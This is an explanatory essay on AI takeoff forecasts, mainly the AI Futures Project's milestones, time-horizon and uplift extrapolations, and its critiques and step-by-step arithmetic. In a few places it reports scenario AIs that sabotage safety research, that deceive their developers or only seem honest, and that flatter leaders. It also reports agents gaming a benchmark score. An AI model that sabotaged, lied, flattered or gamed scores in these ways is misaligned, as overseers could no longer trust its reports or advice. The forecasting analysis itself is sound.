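# When AI Takeoff Scenarios Expect Superhuman Coders, Superhuman Researchers and Trusted Strategic Advisors

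## The scenarios and the milestones they use

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Since 2023, a handful of forecasters have published detailed scenarios and mathematical models of that period. Most describe AI taking over programming at AI companies first, then the rest of AI research, and later expert work in general, including politics and strategy. The forecasters date the coding and research steps and argue about those dates at length, but hardly any say when a head of government could sensibly ask an AI what to do.

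The best-known of these works is *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month story from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo set up after he left OpenAI. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, summarised the story's turning point in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Staff at the leading American company see signs that their AIs are sabotaging safety research, a Chinese project is only a few months behind, and a committee of company and government people has to vote on whether to race on or slow down.

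A real government in that position would want to know whether China would slow down too, whether anyone could verify a deal, and how much a few months' delay would improve safety. An AI with better judgment than the best human advisers would be a great help, if it existed by then and answered honestly. In the story, the most capable AI available specializes in AI research and is also the one under suspicion.

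Outside fiction, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, because they had come to expect the full automation of AI research in 2027. If AI masters research before strategy, governments will have to decide without useful AI advice whether to slow the research, though they might get some help if both skills arrive together.

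### From coder to superintelligence

People define artificial general intelligence (AGI) in so many ways that the AI Futures Project has mostly dropped the term in favor of narrower milestones, which it has reworded twice since *AI 2027*.

The coding milestone of April 2025 was the superhuman coder (SC). *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a technical supplement to the story, defines it strictly. With 5% of its computing power, the company must be able to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has human researchers, and each copy must finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. Coding here means implementing experiments, not choosing which ones to run.

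AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), a simulation, replaced the SC with the automated coder (AC). An AC, running on 5% of the company's computing power, gets as much coding done as the human staff would without AI. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) restated the milestone as the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The AC drops the SC's requirements for 30-fold speed and 30-fold numbers, and Lifland describes the SC as similar to the AC but somewhat stronger. Both definitions compare the AC with humans who have no AI, so a company could reach the milestone while its engineers, working alongside the AI, still add something.

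A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can do all of AI research, which takes both coding and research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and interpreting their results. *AI 2027* describes taste as harder to train than coding because feedback takes longer and there is less data to learn from. The April 2025 definition required a SAR to do the job of the best human researcher, again 30 times faster and in 30 times the numbers. In December 2025 the project dropped both multiples and required only that the AI match the company's top researcher in taste, using 1% of the company's computing power, and also meet the AC standard. The November 2026 definition again compares two workforces, requiring that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The April 2025 definition sets a higher bar than the later ones,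 so SAR dates based on it are not directly comparable with later dates.

Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. This milestone was new in December 2025; the April 2025 supplement had only a still better researcher between superhuman research and superintelligence. Under the AI Futures Project's test, a TED-AI with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, though not all of them at once. Lifland and colleagues describe it more simply as AI that can automate all white-collar work. The project uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI when it plots dates.

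Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the project puts a number on "much". The gap between an ASI and the best human is twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. The same ratio, within AI research alone, defines the "superintelligent AI researcher" that sits between SAR and ASI. For that researcher the December 2025 definition measures the gaps in standard deviations (s):

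s(AI) − s(top human) = 2 × [s(top human) − s(median human)]

The definition places the superintelligent AI researcher three times as far above a company's median researcher as the company's best researcher is. If the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, the AI is nine above it. The definition therefore describes a level of ability that no known researcher has reached.

### Two measures of progress

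Forecasters also place the milestones using the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than it would with humans alone. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company gets as much done in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which *AI 2027* takes to be about half of AI progress, and not growth in computing power. It includes the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to finish, so it rises much less than coding speed does. In the *AI 2027* scenario, a workforce equal to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each sped up 30 times, makes algorithmic progress only four times faster.

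The multiplier is also relative to what humans would have achieved. AI Futures Project gives the example of a training cost that halves every year under human research. A multiplier of 100 would make it halve every 3.65 days until the research hit hard limits. If human researchers would have hit those limits after five to ten years, the AIs would hit them after 18 to 37 days.

The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times or estimates how long people with the relevant expertise need for a set of mostly software tasks. It then runs an AI on the same tasks, fits an S-shaped curve to the AI's success rate as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses the chosen rate. Daniel Filan, who was working at METR when he interviewed Lifland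 for AXRP, pointed out that the human times come from people who succeeded, so a task that one person in 10,000 can do in an hour would count as a one-hour task. The scenarios use the time horizon mainly to estimate when the superhuman coder will arrive. Diplomacy has no equivalent measure, because nobody has a set of timed diplomatic tasks with known right answers.

### Good at strategy, trusted, and worthy of trust

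"Virtually all cognitive work" must include strategic judgment, the ability to choose well in high-stakes, one-off situations where feedback is slow or absent. TED-AI is therefore the first milestone that covers it, and in most forecasts the TED-AI date is the closest thing to a date for AI that is good at strategy. That date is a weak guide, because senior political advisers hold a tiny share of remote jobs and an AI could pass the 95% test while being poor at theirs. The AI Futures Project also calls its translation from research ability to general ability "very rough".

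Whether leaders act on an AI's advice depends on them as much as on the AI, so they can be slow to trust a capable system. Early in *AI 2027*, the company demonstrates a very capable system to the American government, but the president still takes his advice from people. Leaders can also trust a system more than its ability justifies, since one that flatters its users may win their confidence without earning it.

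An AI deserves to be trusted as a strategic advisor only if its advice is both good and honest, and honesty is hard to check from outside. In *AI 2027*, the company trains its model, Agent-3, to be honest, and the rate of deceptive incidents falls. This could mean that the model has become more honest or that it has become better at lying. *AI 2027* concludes that Agent-3 tries to do what looks good to the company instead of what is good. Tests can often expose that difference in code, but with advice on a treaty it may take years to show, after the advice has been acted on.

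None of the milestone definitions requires honesty. Lifland and colleagues forecast the arrival of a SAR but write that companies are not on track to align one, that is, to make its goals match what its developers intend. On their view, knowing when capable AI will arrive would not reassure a government about when it could rely on that AI. Brendan Halstead, however, in his part of the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, thought it plausible that "epistemics and alignment" would be the bottleneck for the automated coder. If so, ability and reliability would be less separate than the definitions imply, because a company is unlikely to replace its engineers with an AI whose reports it cannot believe. But reporting reliably on code is much less demanding than giving candid advice about a rival power.

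### Stories, models, personal forecasts and company targets

A narrative scenario such as *AI 2027* follows one path in detail. The team wrote it period by period, discarded the result and started over, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. Lifland told AXRP that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, but many individual details are still improbable. He recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs end up with. He also said that moving the story by a year would have required a lot of rewriting, so the numerical forecasts mostly explained the team's reasoning after the fact. The takeoff forecast did influence how the team spaced coding, research and superintelligence relative to one another, so the story's spacing is better evidence about their order than its dates are.

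Quantitative models produce a range of dates. The AI Futures Model runs many simulations with different settings, but only some of the settings are based on data, and it describes the rest as intuitive guesses. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) and GATE (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, divide AI research and development into many tasks and track the share that AI can do, from 20% to 100%. Neither has a separate stage for a coder or a strategist.

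A personal forecast is what someone believes after weighing a model against everything else they know. In December 2025, Lifland set his dates for full coding automation later than his model's output, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model that he had not found. Other people forecast without a model of their own. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought a SAR in 2027 was less likely than not, while the AI Futures Project thought it was likely. He also warned that "timelines" may refer to a capability, to an effect on the physical world, or to the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

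Company targets differ from forecasts because a company can aim for a date without thinking it will probably meet it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was working toward an "automated AI researcher". The intern carries out well-defined tasks while people set the priorities, so it is well short of a SAR. Company predictions can also be imprecise. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define the term precisely before estimating the chance at around 6%.

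| Work | Author | Date | Kind | Milestones defined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Tom Davidson | 2023 | Quantitative model | 20% and 100% of tasks automated |
| GATE | Epoch AI | 2025 | Quantitative model | Share of tasks automated |
| *AI 2027* | AI Futures Project | April 2025 | Narrative scenario | SC, SAR, superintelligent AI researcher, ASI |
| *Takeoff Forecast* | Kokotajlo and Lifland | April 2025 | Quantitative model | Full definitions of the same four |
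| Automated research goals | OpenAI | Autumn 2025 | Company target | Research intern, AI researcher |
| *AI Futures Model* | AI Futures Project | December 2025 | Quantitative model with personal forecasts | AC, SAR, superintelligent AI researcher, TED-AI, ASI |
| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Quantitative model with personal forecasts | AC (reworded), TED-AI |
| *Q3.5 Timelines Update* | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Quantitative models with personal forecasts | SAR (reworded), TED-AI |

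The AI Futures Project's dates also assume that no one chooses to slow AI development. *Timelines Forecast* (2025), the supplement that dates the SC, rules out slowdowns chosen by governments or companies. The project was less consistent about this afterwards, but in August 2026 it settled that its forecasts describe what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. For the government in the opening case, they therefore describe what happens if the vote goes against slowing down.

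### Modal and median dates

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was a modal date, the single most likely year. A median date is the one by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the authors' medians for AGI when the scenario was published: 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the story for readability, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

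The modal and median years differ because AI can arrive much later than expected but only a little earlier. For example, a hypothetical forecast might give a 10% chance of arrival in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the remaining 45% spread thinly over the following decades. The modal year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%.

Several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Independent, compared the old modal year with the newer model's output and reported the difference as a delay. Kokotajlo's median had moved later, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but starting the comparison from the mode exaggerates the delay. The newspapers' newer figure was the single date the model produces when every setting is at its median value, which can differ a good deal from the median of all the simulated dates. Comparing a modal date for the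 coder with a median date for the researcher can likewise suggest a gap of years between the two milestones that no forecaster expects.

A scenario writer who picks the most likely next event at every step will leave out surprises that are unlikely at any one step but likely to happen eventually. Lifland's example on AXRP was a drastic event with a 3% chance each month. The writer would leave it out every month, yet it is slightly more likely than not to happen within two years (1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 52%). He thought *AI 2027* probably had too few such events.

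## Dating the automated coder

The automated coder's date is the best supported in the sequence because forecasters can estimate it by extending a measured trend. Even so, the AI Futures Project has moved its estimate by years in both directions since April 2025. The largest move came more from rebuilding its model than from new measurements.

Lifland told AXRP that *AI 2027*'s timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and three professional forecasters from FutureSearch then used two methods to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive for the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*.

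### Extending the time horizon

For the simpler method, Lifland and Jurkovic started from the 80% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 15 minutes. They assumed the horizon would double every 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's figures of seven months for 2019–2025 and 3.5 months for 2024 onward. They then chose the horizon a superhuman coder would need and counted the doublings required to reach it. They added about four months to the resulting time for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies may have better models in-house than they have released. Finally, they shortened the estimate because AI would help with research along the way.

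Jurkovic chose a required horizon of one and a half work-months, while Lifland chose ten work-years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland thought an AI able to do six-month projects at a real company could probably automate large coding projects, but METR's tasks come with clearer feedback than real work. The people METR timed were also often new to the material, and on problems in METR's own code, such people took 5 to 18 times longer than those who knew the code.

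The shape of the trend mattered as well. A constant doubling time gives exponential growth. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T₀ months, then n doublings take

T₀ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

Getting from 15 minutes to ten work-years takes 16.3 doublings. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, they take a little over six years and end in spring 2031. If the first takes 4.5 months and each one after that is 10% shorter than the last, they take 37 months and end in spring 2028.

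Those dates leave out AI's help with research. A later comparison by the AI Futures Project showed that the full method, which includes that help, gave September 2028 for exponential growth and January 2027 for superexponential growth with every setting at Lifland's median. The assumed help therefore moved the exponential date more than two and a half years earlier.

### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on a method meant to list what METR's tasks leave out. It starts with RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research engineering problems. The forecasters estimated when an AI would score about as well as the best human could in eight hours. They then estimated how many more months of progress, at 2024's pace, it would take to get from that AI to a superhuman coder.

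| What the AI still has to master | Lifland (median months) | Jurkovic (median months) | FutureSearch (median months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without tests or a detailed brief | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| An AI company's own projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 30-fold speed and numbers | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
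| Anything the forecasters had missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. These sums are rough and fall below the median of the total delay, because the estimates are skewed towards long delays. In the simulation, however, those months of work took less calendar time, because AI did more and more of the research.

A bug made the code increase the AI speedup too quickly. In an example the AI Futures Project later gave, AI speeds up algorithmic progress 1.1 times at the start and 8.5 times once the superhuman coder arrives. Halfway there, the code produced a speedup of 3.06 instead of the correct 1.87. Fixing the bug moved the median forecast by about nine months.

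As published, the method gave medians of December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. They adjusted these to 2030, 2028 and 2033 to account for factors outside the model, such as geopolitics and the economy.

FutureSearch's forecasters expected AI to manage month-long projects slightly sooner than their co-authors did, but they expected a long wait after that before AI could handle work that has no automatic score. On RE-Bench, AI agents checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 for human experts, and a substantial part of the agents' success came from adjusting starting values until the score rose. An engineer at an AI company often has no such score to check. FutureSearch thought an AI in that job would need to remember and weigh what dozens of colleagues wanted, while their preferences and the company's aims kept changing.

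The forecasters also expected more trouble with large codebases. Fixing one bug might require understanding a million lines of code, and if developers had to train an AI for this on artificial data, producing that data could be a huge job.

Lifland shared some of these worries. AI had repeatedly improved on easily checked benchmarks faster than he expected, but had affected real work less than he expected. He still allowed only six months for work without clear feedback, because he thought an AI able to handle long projects would already have most of the skills needed. If FutureSearch is right, a fully automated coder needs some of the same skills as a political adviser, such as working out what people want when they have not said it explicitly. The gap between automated coding and good strategic advice would then be shorter than the milestone definitions suggest, mainly because automated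 coding would arrive later.

### The dispute over the accelerating curve

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which mainly criticised the superexponential curve. In the formula above, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so even an infinite number of doublings takes only T₀/0.1 months, or 45 months when T₀ is 4.5 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite on the same date whether it starts at 15 minutes or at a nanosecond, and whatever horizon the coder needs. When a Reddit user ran the model's code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026.

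titotal also fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. They matched the past about equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other gave a horizon of a few months.

The critique then questioned the assumed speed-up from AI's help with research. When applied to past years, the forecast's formula implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's contribution was between 3% and 30%. titotal also found that the simulation used a range of dates entered by each forecaster instead of the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores.

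Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth, and agreed that a graph they had shared widely was not typical of the model's output. But they kept the superexponential curve in the model. Lifland argued that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks probably takes much less new skill than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks, so some acceleration is plausible even though the exact formula is fairly arbitrary. He put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 above 10% even without any built-in acceleration. He also defended using judgment, arguing that a model restricted to what the data can support would have to leave out factors that everyone agrees are important.

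*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the disagreement to how closely a curve has to match past data, and finds titotal too strict in several places. That seems fair about the curve, since eleven data points can neither show nor rule out that growth will accelerate. But a model that gives nearly the same answer for any starting point depends little on its data.

Lifland had already revised the forecast in May 2025, after titotal had written most of the critique. He allowed for research getting harder as the easy ideas run out, made acceleration more likely at long horizons than at short ones, and treated its strength as uncertain. His model medians moved to February 2029 for the horizon method and March 2030 for the gaps method. The horizon method's most likely year moved from 2026 to 2027.

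### The rebuilt model of December 2025

The AI Futures Model still starts from METR's trend, but uses it to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires. Effective compute is the computing power used for training, adjusted for better algorithms. If a company learns to get the same result with half the computing power, its effective compute doubles. The model simulates how quickly the leading company's effective compute grows as the company adds hardware, staff and AI help, and the coder arrives when effective compute reaches the required level. Growth can therefore slow if chips or investment run short, which the simple extrapolation does not allow for.

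With Lifland's median settings, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the old horizon method with superexponential growth. The AI Futures Project attributed about two of those years to the largest correction, a smaller speed-up from AI before it fully automates coding. Titotal had tested this part of the model by running it backwards. Slower growth in hardware and staff and the computing power needed for experiments each added about a year. The rest came from revised estimates for other settings, mostly related to the time horizon.

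Kokotajlo kept superexponential growth in his forecast on theoretical grounds, but he also tested the forecast without it. Removing it delayed his date for the automated coder by five years, to 2034, or only to 2030 if he also adopted the doubling time of about four months seen in recent models.

He doubted that the four-month pace would last. In 2024, AI companies had begun to scale up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. They could not keep expanding it so quickly once it took up most of their training budget. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not.

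### What changed in April 2026

The slowdown had not appeared three months later. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had published a new version of its measurements with a faster trend, and progress had continued at that pace with Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut the doubling time he used from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5.

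Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Unlike the new doubling times, which are based on measurements, this change is based only on his impression of that model.

METR's 80% horizon as of May 2026 was 3 hours 6 minutes. A work-year of about 2,000 hours is 645 times as long, or about 9.3 doublings (log₂ 645 ≈ 9.3). At four months per doubling, reaching it would take 37 months. The table compares this constant pace with the April 2025 rule, in which the first doubling takes four months and each later one is 10% shorter than the last.

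| 80% horizon required | Doublings needed | Date at a constant four months | Date if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 work-year | 9.3 | Mid-2029 | June 2028 |
| 3 work-years | 10.9 | Turn of 2030 | August 2028 |
| 125 work-years | 16.3 | Autumn 2031 | Early 2029 |

On the constant trend, the horizon would not reach Kokotajlo's one-year requirement until mid-2029, a year after his median. To reach it by mid-2028, the horizon would have to double every 2.7 months on average. The trend would therefore have to keep speeding up, whether because long tasks become easier to learn or because AI accelerates the research. Doubling times did fall around 2024, so the pace can change, but further speedups may not follow.

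The 125 work-years in the table are Lifland's requirement. In a discussion of the April update on the AI Futures Project's blog, he calculated how much each of his disagreements with Kokotajlo changed the model's date. Replacing Kokotajlo's doubling time with his own moved the date from June to October 2028, and raising the requirement from one work-year to 125 moved it to December 2029. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the higher requirement would add 31 months, but in the model it adds 14. When growth accelerates, even a huge disagreement about the required horizon moves the date relatively little, so the date depends much more on whether the acceleration is real.

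Lifland attributed the disagreement mostly to reliability and to how they count work done in parallel. Kokotajlo thought a lower success rate would be enough for an automated coder. On parallel work, if 100 engineers spend a year on a product, it is unclear whether that is a one-year or a 100-year task. Kokotajlo also argued that the AI only needs a horizon long enough for its abilities to keep growing faster than the tasks it has to do, but Lifland did not fully follow this argument.

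All of these dates assume that results on METR's tasks carry over to real work. Naam disputes this assumption in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google.

### Whether any horizon is long enough

In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project said it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to full automation of coding.

The difficulty lies partly in how a time horizon is defined. On the natural reading, an AI with a one-year horizon is a better choice than a human for coding tasks much shorter than a year, but a worse one for tasks much longer than that. An AI that beats humans at tasks of every length would then have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. This is Kokotajlo's main theoretical reason for expecting horizons to grow faster than exponentially.

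METR's definition, by contrast, measures how often the AI succeeds, not whether a person would succeed more often. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so an AI could be better than every human programmer and still have a finite horizon, because it too would fail at some very long projects. The *Timelines Forecast* acknowledged this in 2025 and said it was unclear how much the idea of an infinite horizon supports acceleration at the lengths it was forecasting.

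The milestone is also hard to define. A reader of the April update pointed out that no company will have to choose between firing its engineers and giving up AI. Losing the engineers might be a catastrophe at one stage, a manageable setback later and a saving later still, and forecasters could disagree about which stage counts as the milestone. The update's team accepted the criticism but said the alternatives they had considered were worse.

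### Coding uplift and revenue

Since December 2025, Kokotajlo had wanted to extend a different trend, coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work because of AI. By August 2026, the group thought it had enough evidence to do so. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the forecasters extend uplift minus one, the part that AI adds. Their simplest version has three inputs, for which Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months for the part that AI adds, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives.

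(20 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 19, and log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings

At five months each, 4.25 doublings take about 21 months, which leads from August 2026 to May 2028.

The estimate of today's uplift is uncertain. The AI Futures Project cites a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey from April 2026, Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at 4 on average. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole, and the figure for coding alone would presumably be higher. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, the calculation gives May 2029 if today's uplift is 1.2 and autumn 2027 if it is 4.

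The doubling time depends heavily on Anthropic's surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the part that AI adds (uplift minus 1) doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it further, to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. The surveys also measured different things. The earlier figure is a median for 30 especially heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the later one is a geometric mean. Employees may overestimate their speed-up, but a constant exaggeration would distort the growth rate less than the level.

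In the full model, the forecasters enter today's uplift and its growth rate, and the simulation calculates how capable AIs must be to get more coding done alone than humans would alone. With median settings, the uplift at that point is 32, which the forecasters think is somewhat too high. The model also lets uplift accelerate as the milestone approaches, although this affects the forecast less than it does with time horizons. The forecasters give uplift the most weight for that reason, and because they have a clearer idea of the uplift an automated coder would bring than of the time horizon it would need.

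The third method extrapolates revenue growth. The leading AI company's annualized revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score from Epoch AI. In August 2026 the index was rising by about 15 points a year, so revenue would grow tenfold each year if the past relationship held. The forecasters expected a slowdown and used five- to sevenfold growth, then guessed how much revenue a company would have when it had just automated its coding. Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

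Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. But the agreement is weaker support than three independent measurements would be, because the same people chose the settings for every method, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before he chose his uplift settings. And all three methods feed into the same simulation of AI research, so a mistake there would affect every date.

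### The medians so far

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Others | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | SC | 2028 | 2030 | Jurkovic 2028, FutureSearch 2033 | – |
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | 2032 | – | Less help from AI before coding is fully automated |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – | Faster doubling of the time horizon |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | Halstead January 2029 | Uplift and revenue added |

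The forecast shifted more between April and December 2025 than the table suggests, because the automated coder is an easier milestone than the superhuman coder and should arrive sooner.

In August 2026, Kokotajlo set his forecast only one month earlier than the model's, because he judged that events were moving at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Halstead thought the model was too confident and reduced its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. Lifland again added time for mistakes he had not found and for the possibility that good training data will be harder to produce than the model assumes.

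Their ranges overlap far more than one would expect from their medians. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Kokotajlo's 80% range runs from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. Both therefore gave at least a 10% chance of an automated coder by mid-2027, less than a year after they published. But Lifland also gave a 10% chance that it would take more than four decades, even if nobody chose to slow down.

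## From automated coding to automated research

In most of the scenarios, people still decide what to code for a while after AI has taken over all the coding at the leading company. Forecasters have much less evidence about when this period will end than about when coding will be automated, because nobody has a long-running measure of how well AI chooses experiments.

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to master coding before research taste, partly because code is easier to check. A company can have an AI write programs, run them against tests and reward the AI when they pass, repeating this millions of times. Finding out whether an experiment was worth running takes much longer. Researchers usually try an idea on a very small model and then, if it works, on larger ones, and each trial uses computing power that other teams could use. Even then, they do not know what the experiments they rejected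 would have shown.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, the company's newest model in January 2027, Agent-2, is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and implementing experiments, but its research taste only matches that of a 25th-percentile scientist at the company. Every researcher now manages a team of AIs, and algorithms improve three times as fast as they would with humans alone.

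The order of the milestones is partly a matter of definition. Coding is part of AI research, so an AI that does all of AI research better than people is already a superhuman coder, and the superhuman researcher cannot arrive before the superhuman coder. An AI with brilliant research taste that coded badly would count as neither. The forecasters are therefore predicting a gap between the two milestones, and Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that there would be none. People have often misjudged which skills would be hard to automate. Great scientists may also differ from great engineers mainly in knowledge, while both plan their work and notice that they are stuck in much the same way.

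### The arithmetic of *AI 2027*

To estimate the gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagined a company that had built a superhuman coder but could not use it for research. Its human staff would have to build a superhuman AI researcher themselves, with no more computing power than before. The time they would need depends on what the coder still lacks.

| What the coder still lacks | Chance | Time for humans alone |
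|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | 0 years |
| Practice on new kinds of training task | 25% | 2 years |
| Practice on new tasks that also take much more computing power | 30% | 5 years |
| Something that requires a scientific advance | 30% | 5 years |

They merged the last three rows into one distribution with a median of four years and an 80% range of 1.5 to 10.

The new training tasks might include replicating a paper or predicting an experiment's result. An AI whose training data stopped six months ago could also try to name the most promising breakthroughs since then. These tasks have checkable answers, but many research decisions do not, and Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledged that this could be a serious obstacle. They hoped that whatever had worked for the less checkable parts of coding would work again. If it did not, the company would need a new method, perhaps one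 that lets an AI learn from far fewer examples. They guessed that finding one would take years but not decades, because researchers working on game-playing AI had overcome many similar barriers within about ten years.

Lifland told AXRP that these human-only times were probably the weakest part of the method, because it is hard to know how to ask people to estimate them.

The next input is the progress multiplier. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought a superhuman coder would make the coding part of research about 100 times faster but would speed up research as a whole much less. Part of the overall speedup would come from giving more of the company's chips to its most important team. Suppose that team has 20% of them. Giving it all the chips today would make it only about 1.5 times faster, because there would be little important work to run on them while the team wrote code. If coding were almost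 instant, the team could start each experiment soon after the last one finished, and having all the chips would make it about five times faster.

They estimated that this flexibility would speed up research as a whole by a factor of 1.5 to 3. They added smaller gains from running cheaper experiments, catching bugs early and testing more things at once, and made a small reduction because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. They multiplied these estimates to get 5.8 and settled on 5. For the superhuman researcher, they settled on 25, based mostly on surveys.

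The multiplier therefore rises from 5 to 25 during the step. They assumed that it grows exponentially, so the geometric mean is a reasonable average:

√(5 × 25) ≈ 11.2, and 4 years / 11.2 ≈ 0.36 years, or about 4.3 months

A more exact calculation gives between 3.9 and 4.8 months, depending on whether the multiplier grows steadily over calendar time or with research completed. Including the 15% chance of no gap lowers the median human-only time to about 3.4 years and the calendar time to 0.3 years, the published median. Four forecasters from FutureSearch expected this step to take longer, with a median of 0.55 years.

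If the multiplier stayed at 5, the same four years would take almost ten months. The assumption that the AI gets better at research while doing it cuts that time by more than half.

The later steps use the same arithmetic.

| Step | Human-only years | Multiplier | Geometric mean | Rough result | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4, or 0 with a 15% chance | 5 to 25 | 11 | 4.3 months | 0.3 years |
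| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 79 | 2.9 months | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 707 | 1.6 months | 0.16 years |

Each step would take humans about five times as long as the one before, but the average multiplier grows seven- to ninefold, so the steps do not get longer. More than a century of human research therefore fits into about a year. The result is extremely uncertain. Assuming the coder arrives in March 2027, the 80% range for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100.

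The estimate for the first step is more stable, but its published range understates the uncertainty. With multipliers of 3 and 10 instead of 5 and 25, four years of human-only work would take just under nine months. If the step also required ten years of human-only work instead of four, it would take 22 months. The published 90th percentile was only 0.95 years, or about 11 months, because the simulation varied the human-only times but kept the multipliers fixed.

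There is also reason to doubt the multipliers. When Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the researcher's multiplier with the method they had used for the coder, they got 417. They thought this was much too high and relied on surveys instead, but they acknowledged that the result was also evidence against their figure of 5 for the coder.

### A curve for research taste

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 treats research taste as a quantity that rises with effective compute, and it does not use human-only years. According to the AI Futures Project, the length of the step from coder to researcher depends mainly on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's taste is when coding becomes fully automated, and how quickly its taste improves after that.

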